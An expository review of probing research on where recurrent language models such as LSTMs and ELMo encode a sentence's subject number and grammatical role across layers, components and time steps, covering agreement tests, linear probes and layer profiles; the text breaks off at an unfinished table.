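# Where recurrent language models encode the subject of a sentence: probing layer by layer

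## Recurrent layers, grammatical subjects and what a probe does

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read in a vector, a list of numbers. A recurrent language model is a recurrent network that predicts the next word of a text. Keeping track of the subject of a sentence depends heavily on that memory. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb is "greet" rather than "greets" because of "boys", four words earlier. When the network has to predict the verb, "boys" is no longer part of its input, so any information it still has about the word must be somewhere in its vectors. Researchers have been trying to find out where since the early 1990s.

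### Predicting the next word

Before training, a network's guesses are no better than chance. The network receives the opening of a passage and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The training procedure compares this output with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its error on that opening. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes this loop for the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, which uses earlier words directly instead of carrying a memory forward. Recurrent networks learn in the same way. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2013) showed that networks with several recurrent layers could produce long, structured sequences after training only to predict the next step.

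The network is trained to predict the next word, without labels for which words are nouns or whether a noun is singular or plural. If its vectors come to carry this information, they do so because it helps with that prediction.

### One layer, one time step at a time

Each word enters the network as a vector, $x_t$, where $t$ is the time step: the moment at which the network has just read word number $t$. The simplest recurrent layer, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, combines that vector with the layer's own output from the previous time step. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, write it as

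$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

The result, $h_t$, is the hidden state. The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$ are learned in training and stay the same at every time step. Tanh squeezes each number to between −1 and 1. In the example sentence, "boys" is word 2 and "car" is word 5, so by the time the network has processed "car", any trace of "boys" has gone through three more rounds of multiplying, mixing with a new word and squeezing. Information can survive this, but the layer has no built-in mechanism for preserving it.

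The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds that protection. An LSTM layer has a second vector, the memory cell $c_t$, and three gates, which are vectors of values between 0 and 1. Two equations govern the memory, given here much as in Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*:

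$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde{c}_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)$$

The circle means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\tilde{c}_t$ is a candidate for new content, with values between −1 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each entry in the old cell stays, from 0 (erased) to 1 (kept whole). The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters the cell. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell passes into the hidden state, which is the only part the rest of the network receives.

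Suppose one entry of the cell is 0.9 after "boys", and that this value means "plural". If the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0 for the next three words, the entry is still 0.9 at "car". If the forget gate were 0.5 instead, the entry would shrink to about 0.11. The layer computes the gates at each time step from its current input and its own previous hidden state, so a gate can be open for a word in one sentence and closed for the same word in another. Mamba, a recurrent language model from 2023, has a gating path that resembles parts of the LSTM.

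### Stacking layers

Most recurrent language models stack several such layers. The first layer reads the word vectors. The second reads the first layer's hidden states in place of words, and so on upward. *Stacked* here means only this change of input, as the forget gate of the second layer shows in an equation adapted from *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025):

$$f_t^{(2)} = \sigma\left(W h_t^{(1)} + U h_{t-1}^{(2)} + b\right)$$

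The superscripts are layer numbers, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term inside the brackets comes from the layer below at the same time step, and the second comes from the same layer one time step earlier. The other gates and the candidate have the same form but use their own matrices.

Information therefore moves upward through the layers and forward through time, but each layer passes its memory cell only forward in time. If the first layer holds "plural" in its cell, the second layer receives it only when the first layer's output gate lets it into the hidden state. In a two-layer network, the grammatical number of "boys" could move up immediately and stay in the second layer until the verb. It could also stay in the first layer and move up at "near", at the second "the" or at "car". Both could happen, since the network can easily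 copy information. The equations allow all of these routes, and only measurements on a trained network can show which ones it uses.

Many of those measurements concern one network, which Kristina Gulordava and colleagues released in 2018. It has two LSTM layers of 650 units each, so every hidden state, memory cell and gate is a list of 650 numbers. It was trained on Wikipedia, and its output layer covers 50,000 words.

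### Three senses of "subject"

Studies of "the subject" in language models measure at least three different things. Subject number is whether the subject is singular or plural, and in the example sentence it is plural. Subject role is whether a noun is the grammatical subject, rather than the object or some other noun. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) isolates subject role with pairs such as "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef", which have the same words but different subjects. Subject entity is the person or thing that a factual statement is about. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) uses the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played", where Michael Jordan is the subject entity and "basketball" is the correct continuation.

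The three senses do not always coincide. A vector might encode "plural" without encoding which noun was plural or that noun's role in the sentence. In "The capital of France is Paris", the grammatical subject is "capital", but a study of factual recall might well treat France as the subject entity and "capital" as part of the relation. A result about one sense is therefore weak evidence about the others, even in the same network.

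Probing for grammatical role is difficult because a word's meaning often reveals its role. For example, "chef" is more likely than "onion" to be the subject of "chopped". Papadimitriou and colleagues trained classifiers to tell subjects from objects in two transformers, BERT and GPT-2, and found high accuracy from the lowest layers up. When they looked only at nouns in unexpected roles, classifications from the lower layers mostly followed the word's meaning, and only higher layers gave accurate results. Averaging over ordinary sentences had hidden this difference.

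### Agreement and attractors

Number is the most studied property of the subject in recurrent networks, because English makes it visible in the verb. A third-person present-tense verb has to match its subject in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) turned this rule into a test for LSTMs. To test a language model, the researcher feeds in "the boys near the car" and compares the probabilities of "greet" and "greets" as the next word. The model passes on that sentence if "greet" has the higher probability.

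Many sentences reveal little about whether a model has learned grammar, because the subject often stands right before the verb and the model could get the answer right by matching the verb to the most recent noun. Linzen and colleagues trained one LSTM on only the nouns of each sentence, in order, and it still erred in fewer than 5% of cases. The hard cases contain an attractor, a noun between subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" the attractor is "cabinet", and in the example sentence it is "car". The most-recent-noun rule always fails when the last noun before the verb is an attractor.

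Ignoring every noun after the first would not be enough either. Linzen and colleagues also compare openings such as "The toy of the boys" and "The toy that the boys". The next verb has to agree with "toy" after the first opening but with "boys" after the second, because the function word "that" opens a clause with its own subject.

Agreement makes a good test of memory because it breaks down into jobs that fall at known moments. The network has to store the subject's number, protect it from other nouns and deliver it when the verb is due. Lakretz and colleagues spell out how an LSTM could do this with its gates. At the subject, the forget gate closes to clear old content and the input gate opens to let the number in. Until the verb, the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0. The output gate opens just before the verb. For the example sentence the schedule looks like this:

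| Time step | Word just read | What has to happen to the subject's number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | Nothing yet |
| 2 | boys | Store "plural" |
| 3 | near | Keep it |
| 4 | the | Keep it |
| 5 | car | Keep it despite a singular noun, and deliver it for the next word |
| 6 | greet | The job is done, and the verb itself now shows the number |
| 7 | the | Nothing |
| 8 | guy | Nothing |

The network predicts each word before reading it, so at time step 5 "plural" has to reach the output even though the latest input is a singular noun.

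Agreement is also practical to test because the verb's form gives the correct answer, which lets researchers collect hundreds of thousands of test sentences without identifying the subject of each.

### The basic probe

The agreement test shows whether a network gets the verb right, but not where the network stored the subject's number before it reached the verb. To find out, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the network's internal vectors while the network stays fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied probes to image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a system. Hupkes and colleagues developed a version for recurrent networks called a "diagnostic classifier", and both terms remain in use.

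The basic probe is logistic regression. For a vector $v$ from inside the network, it computes

$$p(\text{plural} \mid v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot v + b)}}$$

The probe multiplies each entry of $v$ by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and turns the sum into a probability. It classifies the subject as plural if the probability is above 0.5 and singular if it is below. For a vector of 650 numbers, the probe has 651 values to learn. Fitting them cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, so a low score is unlikely to be due to the starting values.

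To train a probe, a researcher runs many sentences through the network, saves the vector of interest from each and labels it with the subject's number. The researcher fits the probe's weights on some of the sentences and scores it on the rest, because a probe with hundreds of weights can fit its training examples partly by luck. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, guessing gives 50%, and a score well above that suggests that the vector carries the number. In the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues, however, only 32% of subjects are plural, so a probe that always answered "singular" would score 68%. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that an accuracy means little without something to compare it with, and researchers have since devised controls for what a probe learns by memorising its training data.

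Hupkes and colleagues chose a linear probe because a more powerful classifier might work out the answer from raw information in the vector instead of reading off what the network had already worked out. A linear probe's accuracy therefore measures how accessible information is, not how much of it there is. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the raw computer data for the same picture. The printout contains at least as much information, but nobody would spot the lion in it. Similarly, a higher layer can score better than the layer below it even though all its information about the sentence comes from that lower layer.

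Probing gates requires more caution. The top layer's hidden state feeds the output directly, so a linear probe should be able to find what matters there, but a gate's contents take effect only after a multiplication and a non-linear step. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that a probe for gates may need to be more complex, and warn that it might then find features the network never uses.

### Eighty vectors for one sentence

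The example sentence has eight words, so the network processes it in eight time steps. At each step, each of the network's two layers produces five vectors that a researcher can probe, called the layer's components: the hidden state, the memory cell, and the forget, input and output gates. Two layers, five components and eight time steps give 80 vectors, and a researcher can train a probe on each one to predict whether the subject is singular or plural. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, collected vectors this way from the network of Gulordava and colleagues. To say where the network encodes the subject's number, a researcher therefore has to give the layer, the component and the time step, such as "in the second layer, in the memory cell, at time step 5". Claims that give only the layer average over components and time steps.

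Each of these probes has to be trained on many sentences. A probe for the second layer's memory cell at time step 5, for example, needs that vector from hundreds of sentences with the same structure, some with singular and some with plural subjects. Researchers can instead pool the time steps and train one probe for each combination of layer and component, ten in all. Giulianelli and colleagues did both. Pooling favours an encoding that stays the same throughout the sentence, while separate probes can also detect one that changes from word to word.

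At time step 1 the network has read only "the", which could also begin "the boy near the car". If the network starts every sentence from the same state, all ten vectors are identical in the two cases, so a probe that beats chance there suggests a fault in the experiment. A high score at time step 6 is unsurprising because "greet" is itself a plural form. Only time steps 3 to 5 test the network's memory.

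Lakretz and colleagues vary the number of both nouns independently: "the boy near the car", "the boy near the cars", "the boys near the car" and "the boys near the cars". If a researcher tested only the first and last of these, a probe at time step 5 could score perfectly by detecting the number of the noun the network has just read. That shortcut gives the wrong answer for the other two sentences, where the nouns differ in number.

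Even a perfect score there would show only that a probe can recover the number from the vector. The network uses the number only if removing or changing it alters the network's predictions. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) found that parts of GPT-2 can track a subject without determining the model's predictions. They studied four attention heads, components that gather information from earlier words, which consistently link verbs to their subjects. When they forced all four to attend to a different noun, the model still on average preferred continuations that suited the true subject.

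## Early evidence that recurrent networks keep track of the subject (1991–2018)

Some of the earliest evidence that a recurrent network keeps track of the subject comes from *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991). Elman trained a simple recurrent network with 70 hidden units to predict the next word in a miniature version of English, then plotted how its hidden state changed at every time step. The network had only one recurrent layer, so Elman could not compare layers.

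### Elman's miniature English

The language had 23 items: nouns such as "boy" and "boys", 12 verb forms, the pronoun "who" and a full stop. Verbs had to agree with their subjects, and relative clauses could contain others, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear". Each item entered the network as a string of bits with a single 1 in an arbitrary place. This made the input for "boys" no more similar to that for "boy" than to that for "chase", so the network had to learn which nouns were plural from word order alone.

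Elman trained the network in four phases of 10,000 sentences each, raising the share of sentences with relative clauses from zero to 75%. In pilot runs that began with the full mixture, the network had failed to learn the task. After the staged training, it did well on new sentences. After "boy", it predicted either a singular verb or "who". After "boys who Mary chases", it predicted a main verb that agreed with "boys", despite the singular noun and verb in between.

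Seventy numbers per word are hard to plot, so Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. This meant running the training sentences through the finished network, saving the hidden states and computing their covariance matrix $C$. The directions are the eigenvectors of that matrix:

$$C v_k = \lambda_k v_k$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along direction $v_k$, and the direction with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component. The position of a hidden state along component $k$ is

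$$s_k(t) = v_k \cdot (h_t - \bar{h})$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. This is almost the same arithmetic as in a linear probe, but a probe's weights come from labelled examples, whereas these directions depend only on variance. Elman then looked through the plots for components that lined up with some part of the grammar.

The second component separated singular from plural subjects. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had occurred in training. Both sentences continue with "who boys chase" after the first word, so any difference between the hidden states at those three words must come from the first word. Along the second component, the hidden states for the two sentences stayed apart throughout those words and came together once the network had read the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer affects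 which words can follow.

These two paths alone cannot establish that the component encoded number. A component that separated "boy" from "boys" but not "girl" from "girls" would produce the same two paths. Number is the more likely explanation, because the network also predicted the right verb forms after the other nouns. Elman did not alter the second component to see whether the predictions changed, so it remains unknown whether the network used it.

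Subject role appeared along other directions. In "boy sees boy" and "boy chases boy", the subject fell in one region along the first and third components and the object fell below it, although both were the same noun. The subject was also the first word of each sentence, so some of the difference may reflect position rather than role.

Elman also found that the hidden states differed between the first and second relative clauses of "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", even though a good prediction requires nothing from earlier clauses. A recurrent network can evidently carry information that does not help it predict the next word, which complicates later attempts to infer what a network uses from what its vectors contain.

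### Agreement in Wikipedia sentences

A language of 23 items could not show whether recurrent networks would keep track of subjects in ordinary text. Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb. They trained on 9% and kept 90% for testing to have enough examples of rare constructions.

They compared two main ways of training an LSTM. In the first, an LSTM with 50 units read the words before the verb, and a logistic regression classifier used its final state to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. This resembles a probe, except that training also adjusted the LSTM to reduce the classifier's errors, so the whole network learned to keep the information the task required. In the second, they trained the LSTM as an ordinary language model and tested it by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the singular and plural forms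 of the verb.

The network trained directly on number made errors in only 0.83% of test sentences. The error rate was about 4% with one attractor between subject and verb and 17.6% with four. An LSTM that received only the nouns made errors in up to 84% of the hardest sentences, so the full network must have been using other words to work out which noun the verb agreed with. Function words seem to have been especially important. In sentences with one attractor, the error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause, 9.9% with a relative clause that opened with a word such as "that", and 25% when that word was missing, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

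The language model made errors in 6.78% of sentences overall, about eight times as many. On the hardest sentences it did worse than chance, so the attractors were biasing it towards the wrong form. Linzen and colleagues also tested a much larger Google language model, with two LSTM layers of 8,192 units each, trained on a billion words. It still chose the wrong form in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor, compared with 32.6% for the small language model on the same sentences. They concluded that an LSTM can learn agreement but that predicting the next word does not teach it well enough.

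They also plotted the activity of all 50 units in the network that had learned number directly, as it read openings such as "The toy of the boys" and "The toy that the boys". One unit held the number of "toy" throughout the first opening. In the second, it reset at "that" and switched, correctly, to the number of "boys". When the researchers made the clause longer, the unit gradually went back to behaving as if there were no clause. Another unit held the number of the main subject throughout, and a third followed the most recent noun. The researchers made these observations by eye on a small set of constructed sentences, using a network whose only task was number. A language model has to store many other things, and its units may not have such distinct roles.

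### Nonsense sentences

Two studies in 2018 contradicted the pessimistic conclusion about language models. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, trained LSTM language models on Wikipedia text in English, Italian, Hebrew and Russian, after searching carefully for good training settings. On the sentences of Linzen and colleagues, their English model made far fewer errors than the Google model and came close to the network trained directly on number. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, found that LSTM language models learn agreement if they have enough capacity. Capacity alone cannot explain the Google model's worse results, since it had more than 12 times as many units per layer as the 650-unit network of Gulordava and colleagues.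 Gulordava and colleagues suspected that careful tuning mattered but did not establish which differences between the models explained the results.

Their main concern was that a model could choose the right verb from meaning alone. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not, without using grammar. To remove such clues, they replaced every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form, leaving function words in place. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The new sentence makes no sense, but its last verb still has to be singular.

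In English, the LSTMs chose the right form in 81.0% of the original sentences and 74.1% of the nonsense ones, averaged over the five best models. A conventional model that used only the four preceding words scored 63.4% and 43.4%. An LSTM restricted to windows of five words scored 70.2% and 58.2%. The full LSTM's advantage on nonsense sentences is good evidence that it used information from further back and that this information was at least partly grammatical.

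The English averages, however, combine opposite results from two constructions. The test had only 41 original English sentences, each with nine nonsense versions. In one construction, a clause separates a subject from its verb, and accuracy fell from 89.6% on the originals to 68.7% on the nonsense versions, a much larger drop than in the averages. In the other, the final verb has to match an earlier verb, as in "presents ... and states", and accuracy rose from 67.5% to 82.5%. Gulordava and colleagues attributed the low score on the originals to ambiguous sentences such as "if you have any questions or need", where the last word could also be a noun. Meaning therefore seems to have helped the English models considerably with agreement between a subject and a distant verb.

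Results in the other languages were stronger. In Italian, the LSTMs scored 92.1% on original sentences and 85.5% on nonsense sentences, compared with 94.5% and 88.4% for native speakers. Among the 68 English LSTMs that the researchers trained during their search, those that predicted ordinary text better tended to do better on agreement, with an absolute correlation of 0.78. This undermines the earlier claim that word prediction provides too weak a training signal for learning agreement. Transformers later did even better. Millière reports near-perfect scores for BERT on the Wikipedia test, with no noticeable decline as attractors were added.

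### What a correct verb leaves unknown

Even when a network reliably chooses "greet" after "the boys near the car", its output does not show which layer or component held the subject's number, or in what form. The network could get the same score by storing the number of "boys" until the verb was due, or by converting that number into a prediction of a plural verb as soon as it processed "boys" and carrying the prediction forward.

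Errors are just as hard to interpret. If the network predicts "greets", it may no longer encode that "boys" is plural, or it may still encode this but give more weight to "car". Linzen and colleagues also point out that their test combines finding the subject with deciding whether it is singular or plural. One error was on "5 paragraphs is pretty lengthy", where the writer treated a plural noun phrase as a single quantity. A network could correctly identify "paragraphs" as the subject and still get this sentence wrong.

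Millière distinguishes behavioural studies, which look at a model's responses to chosen inputs, from probing studies, which try to read information from its internal vectors, and interventional studies, which change those vectors. The agreement scores are behavioural evidence. Nonsense sentences strengthen that evidence by ruling out some shortcuts, but they don't show where the network encodes information about the subject. Gulordava and colleagues ended their paper by saying that they wanted to understand what kind of syntactic information the networks encode, and how.

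### Classifiers on whole-sentence vectors

Other researchers had already begun to train classifiers on the vectors. They mostly started with encoders, networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector, from which a second network, the decoder, produces output such as a translation. Many encoders were LSTMs, so their vectors give some evidence of what recurrent networks can store, but they were not language models because they did not predict each next word of the text they read.

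Shi, Padhi and Knight studied translation encoders in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (2016). They used logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as the basic linear probe, for tasks that included predicting the tense of a sentence's main verb and the sequence of the sentence's largest phrases. These tasks concern the grammar of the whole sentence, so success on them shows little about whether an encoder keeps the grammatical number of a particular noun.

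In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) justified the method by arguing that if a classifier cannot learn to predict a property from a sentence's vector, the vector does not encode that property, or at least not in a useful way. They tested three simple properties: the sentence's length, which words it contained and which of two words came first. None of these concerns subjects, but the results show that a good score can easily mislead.

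To test for word order, Adi and colleagues gave a classifier the sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and it had to predict which word came first. With sentence vectors from an LSTM trained to reproduce its input, the classifier was right in up to 91% of cases. With a plain average of the word vectors, it was right in 70%, although an average doesn't depend on word order and guessing would give 50%. When the classifier received only the two words, without the averaged vector, its accuracy fell by only about 3 points, because it had learned from its training examples that some English words tend to come before others. Removing the LSTM's vector reduced accuracy much more, so that vector did contain information about the word order of the particular sentence.

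### Subject number and object number

*What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) made the number of the subject a standard test. It was one of ten tasks, and another tested the number of the direct object. Each task had 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences from a collection of books. In the two number tasks, singular and plural were equally common, and no noun was the target in both training and test sentences, so a classifier could not succeed by memorising that "boys" is plural. Elman's two plotted sentences do not rule out that kind of explanation.

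The LSTM encoders had two layers and read each sentence in both directions. Conneau and colleagues made a single vector from each sentence, either by taking the last hidden state or by taking the highest value of each entry across all the words' hidden states. The table gives the accuracy of their classifiers, in percent.

| Source of the sentence vector | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|
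| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Average of word vectors ("bag of vectors") | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| Untrained LSTM, last state | 84.7 | 74.7 |
| Untrained LSTM, highest values | 85.8 | 81.9 |
| LSTM trained to predict the next sentence, last state | 80.5 | 77.1 |
| LSTM trained to predict the next sentence, highest values | 85.0 | 80.6 |
| LSTM trained on English–French translation, last state | 89.7 | 89.5 |
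| LSTM trained on English–French translation, highest values | 90.3 | 89.1 |
| Estimated ceiling | 88.0 | 86.5 |

The bag of vectors reaches 82.1% for subject number, which makes the translation encoder's 89.7% less impressive as evidence that the encoder had learned to keep track of the subject. The bag of vectors has no information about word order, so it cannot distinguish "the boys near the car" from "the car near the boys". Conneau and colleagues explain its high score by the redundancy of ordinary text. In 75.9% of the test sentences, the number of the subject is also the most common number among the words. A classifier can therefore do well by detecting whether a sentence is mostly singular or mostly plural, without any information about which noun is the subject.

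The untrained LSTM narrows the gap further. Its recurrent weights were random, but its inputs were pretrained word vectors, which already contain information about number. Random mixing preserved enough of this information for the LSTM to score 84.7% on subject number, so training on translation added only 5 points. On object number, translation training added almost 15 points when the vector was the last state, and about 7 when it was the highest values. These encoders therefore give stronger evidence of learned tracking for objects than for subjects. With both kinds of vector, the encoder trained to predict the next sentence, the closest of these to a language model, scored lower on subject number than the untrained LSTM. Untrained networks have since become one of several standard comparisons for probes.

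The translation encoder scores above the ceiling, which is only an estimate. Conneau and colleagues took their labels from an automatic parser. One of them checked 200 test sentences by hand and found 88% of the subject-number labels correct. With a sample this small, that figure could easily be off by 2 or 3 points, so scores of around 90% may be at the ceiling. An encoder trained to produce parse trees scored 94.4% with its last state. Its training data came from the same parser, and Conneau and colleagues think it had learned to reproduce the parser's mistakes.

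Their main results came from a classifier with a hidden layer, but logistic regression did nearly as well, scoring 87.6% on the last state of the translation encoder. A linear probe could therefore recover most of what the classifier found.

### The limits of a single vector

Even a perfect score on these tests would not show where the network encodes the subject's number. The last state depends on every earlier time step and on both layers, so it cannot show which of them carried the number. Taking the highest value of each entry mixes the time steps, so one entry of the resulting vector may come from the hidden state at "boys" and the next from the hidden state at "car", and the vector does not indicate which. Neither kind of vector includes the memory cells or the gates.

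A whole-sentence vector is also taken too late for studying agreement. It covers the verb as well as the subject, so a classifier could recover "plural" from "greet" even if the encoder had lost all information about "boys". To avoid both problems, researchers studying agreement began to apply diagnostic classifiers at each word.

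## Comparing layers in stacked recurrent networks (2017–2020)

From 2017, researchers probed a separate vector for each word at each layer, instead of one for the whole sentence, and compared how easily they could read the same property from different layers. Most studied a word's part of speech, its meaning or its place in the sentence structure. Klafka and Ettinger (2020) studied the subject directly in *Spying on your neighbors*, asking which words of a sentence carry the subject noun's number, gender and animacy.

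### One probe for each layer

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, froze a trained network and fitted the same kind of probe to each of its layers in turn, with the same sentences and the same labels for the words. The accuracy at layer $\ell$ is

$$A(\ell) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\, g_\ell\!\left(h_n^{(\ell)}\right) = y_n \right]$$

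where $h_n^{(\ell)}$ is the layer's vector for test word $n$, $y_n$ is the correct label and $g_\ell$ is the probe trained on that layer. The bracket counts as 1 when the probe is right and 0 when it is wrong. Plotting $A(\ell)$ against $\ell$ gives a layer profile. Most profiles also include the word vectors that enter the first recurrent layer, because their score shows what a probe can achieve without any context.

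Such a profile shows where the network encodes the subject only if the probe suits every layer equally well, which it may not. For example, the first layer might mark a plural with a high value in one entry, while the second marks a plural with a high value in exactly one of two entries and a singular with both high or both low. A linear probe can read the first code perfectly but cannot read the second, so the profile would fall at the second layer even though no information had been lost.

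The choice of probe can matter more than the choice of layer. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) tested several probes on ELMo, a pair of LSTM language models. On one test of sentence structure, a linear probe scored 67.5% and a probe with one hidden layer scored 78.8%, each on its best layer. Few differences between layers in this literature are as large as this 11-point gap. Some researchers therefore checked their results with more than one probe. Belinkov and colleagues found that a linear classifier gave lower scores but similar trends, and Klafka and Ettinger found similar results with three sizes of classifier. However, the ranking of ELMo's two layers can change when the comparison controls for what a probe memorises.

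### Word form and meaning in translation encoders

The first of these comparisons, by Belinkov and colleagues, used translation systems. They trained LSTMs with two layers of 500 units on transcripts of TED talks in several languages, then probed the encoder. The probe had to predict each word's part of speech or its full morphological tag, which describes its grammatical form. Some tags distinguish singular from plural nouns, so the task includes predicting a word's own number, but not the number of a subject several words earlier.

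The first layer nearly always scored highest. For German, part-of-speech accuracy was 91.1% for the word vectors, 93.6% for the first layer and 93.5% for the second. For French, it was 92.1%, 95.1% and 94.6%. The exception was a Czech network that built its word vectors from letters, where the second layer scored 80.6% and the first 79.1%. Yet two-layer networks translated better than one-layer networks, so the second layer evidently helped. Belinkov and colleagues hypothesized that lower layers mainly encode the form of words and higher layers their meaning, but none of their probes tested meaning.

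Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) followed up with *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained four-layer LSTMs to translate English into five languages and compared part-of-speech tags with 66 semantic tags, which make distinctions that parts of speech miss. For example, "herself" is a pronoun in both "Sarah bought herself a book" and "Sarah herself bought a book", but it refers back to Sarah in the first and adds emphasis in the second.

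| Accuracy (%), average over five target languages | Word vectors | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Fourth layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 87.9 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| Semantic tag | 81.8 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 88.2 |

The fourth layer was 0.4 points more accurate than the first on semantic tags. The difference was statistically significant for every target language except Chinese, but with 265,500 test words even a small difference can be significant. Part-of-speech accuracy barely changed from the first layer up, and it was close to the 91.95% achieved by giving each word its most frequent tag. These averages are weak evidence for a division between form and meaning.

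The results for individual tags provide somewhat better support. The fourth layer's largest advantage was on discourse relations, such as whether "and" joins two clauses or just two words. This distinction often depends on a long stretch of the sentence. The first layer did better on words such as "not" and "must", perhaps because a probe can memorise so few words.

The same study included a network trained to reproduce its English input. It did so almost perfectly, yet accuracy on both kinds of tag fell steadily from the first layer to the fourth, from 89.4% to 86.9% for parts of speech and from 84.5% to 82.1% for semantic tags. Since this network had the same number of layers as the translation networks and read the same language, the difference in how accuracy changed across layers must come largely from the task it had learned.

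### The two layers of ELMo

*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which consists of two LSTM language models. One reads from left to right and predicts the next word, and the other reads from right to left and predicts the previous word. Each has two layers. At every word, ELMo joins the two models' hidden states layer by layer, so its vector for a word like "boys" reflects the words after it as well as those before it.

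A linear probe for part of speech scored 97.3% on the first layer and 96.8% on the second. The second layer did better at identifying word sense, such as whether "play" means a theatre piece or a move in baseball. Peters and colleagues averaged the vectors for each sense in a labelled collection, then assigned each new word to the sense with the nearest average. The first layer scored 67.4 and the second 69.0 on F1, which accounts for both missed and wrong answers. Always choosing the most common sense scored 65.9, so the second layer's improvement over that rule was roughly twice the first's.

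CoVe, a translation encoder with two LSTM layers, showed the same reversal. Its first layer scored higher on part of speech (93.3% against 92.8%), and its second scored higher on word sense (64.7 against 59.4). Finding this pattern in two differently trained networks makes chance a less likely explanation. But the tests used a trained classifier for part of speech and a comparison of distances for word sense, and these methods may favour different layers.

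*Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison of layers to relations between words. It compared two- and four-layer LSTMs with a transformer and a convolutional network. In the first layer of the four-layer LSTM, words from the same phrase had similar vectors. In the top layer, the verbs in an example sentence had similar vectors, as did "it" and the noun it referred to, "government". Peters and colleagues concluded that in all these networks the lower layers capture local syntax and the upper layers capture longer-distance relations. These include the relation between a subject and a distant verb, but neither paper tested agreement layer by layer.

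### Phrases within phrases

Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, came closer to the grammar of subjects by asking whether higher layers hold larger pieces of sentence structure. A parse tree groups words into phrases, and those into larger phrases, up to the whole sentence. A word's parent label names the smallest phrase that contains it, the grandparent label names the next one up, and the great-grandparent label names the one above that. In "the boys near the car", the parent of "car" is the noun phrase "the car", the grandparent is the prepositional phrase "near the car", and the great-grandparent is the whole noun phrase "the boys near the car".

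In a simple sentence such as "the boys greet the guy", the grandparent label also separates subject from object. The noun phrase "the boys" is directly under the sentence node, while "the guy" is inside the verb phrase. Predicting grandparent labels therefore requires some of the information that distinguishes subjects from objects. But the scores average over all kinds of words, so they do not measure subject role itself.

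Blevins and colleagues probed four-layer networks, each trained on one of four tasks: dependency parsing (working out which word depends on which), semantic role labelling (who did what to whom), English–German translation and language modelling. The language model, like ELMo, was a pair of networks reading in opposite directions. The probe had one hidden layer of 300 units. This table gives the layer with the highest accuracy in each case.

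| Training objective | Part of speech | Parent | Grandparent | Great-grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency parsing | Input | Third | Fourth | Fourth |
| Semantic role labelling | First | Second | Third | Third |
| Translation | First | Third | Fourth | Fourth |
| Language modelling | Second | Second | Second | Second |

In the first three rows, larger structures are easiest to read from higher layers. (The parser received the correct parts of speech as input, which explains its first entry.) Blevins and colleagues suggest that each layer builds on the simpler structure in the layer below. The language model is the exception, with all four of its profiles peaking at the second layer, so the paper's best-known result comes from the networks that are not language models.

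The language model's full scores give a more mixed picture.

| Language model, accuracy (%) | Most frequent label | Input | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Fourth layer |
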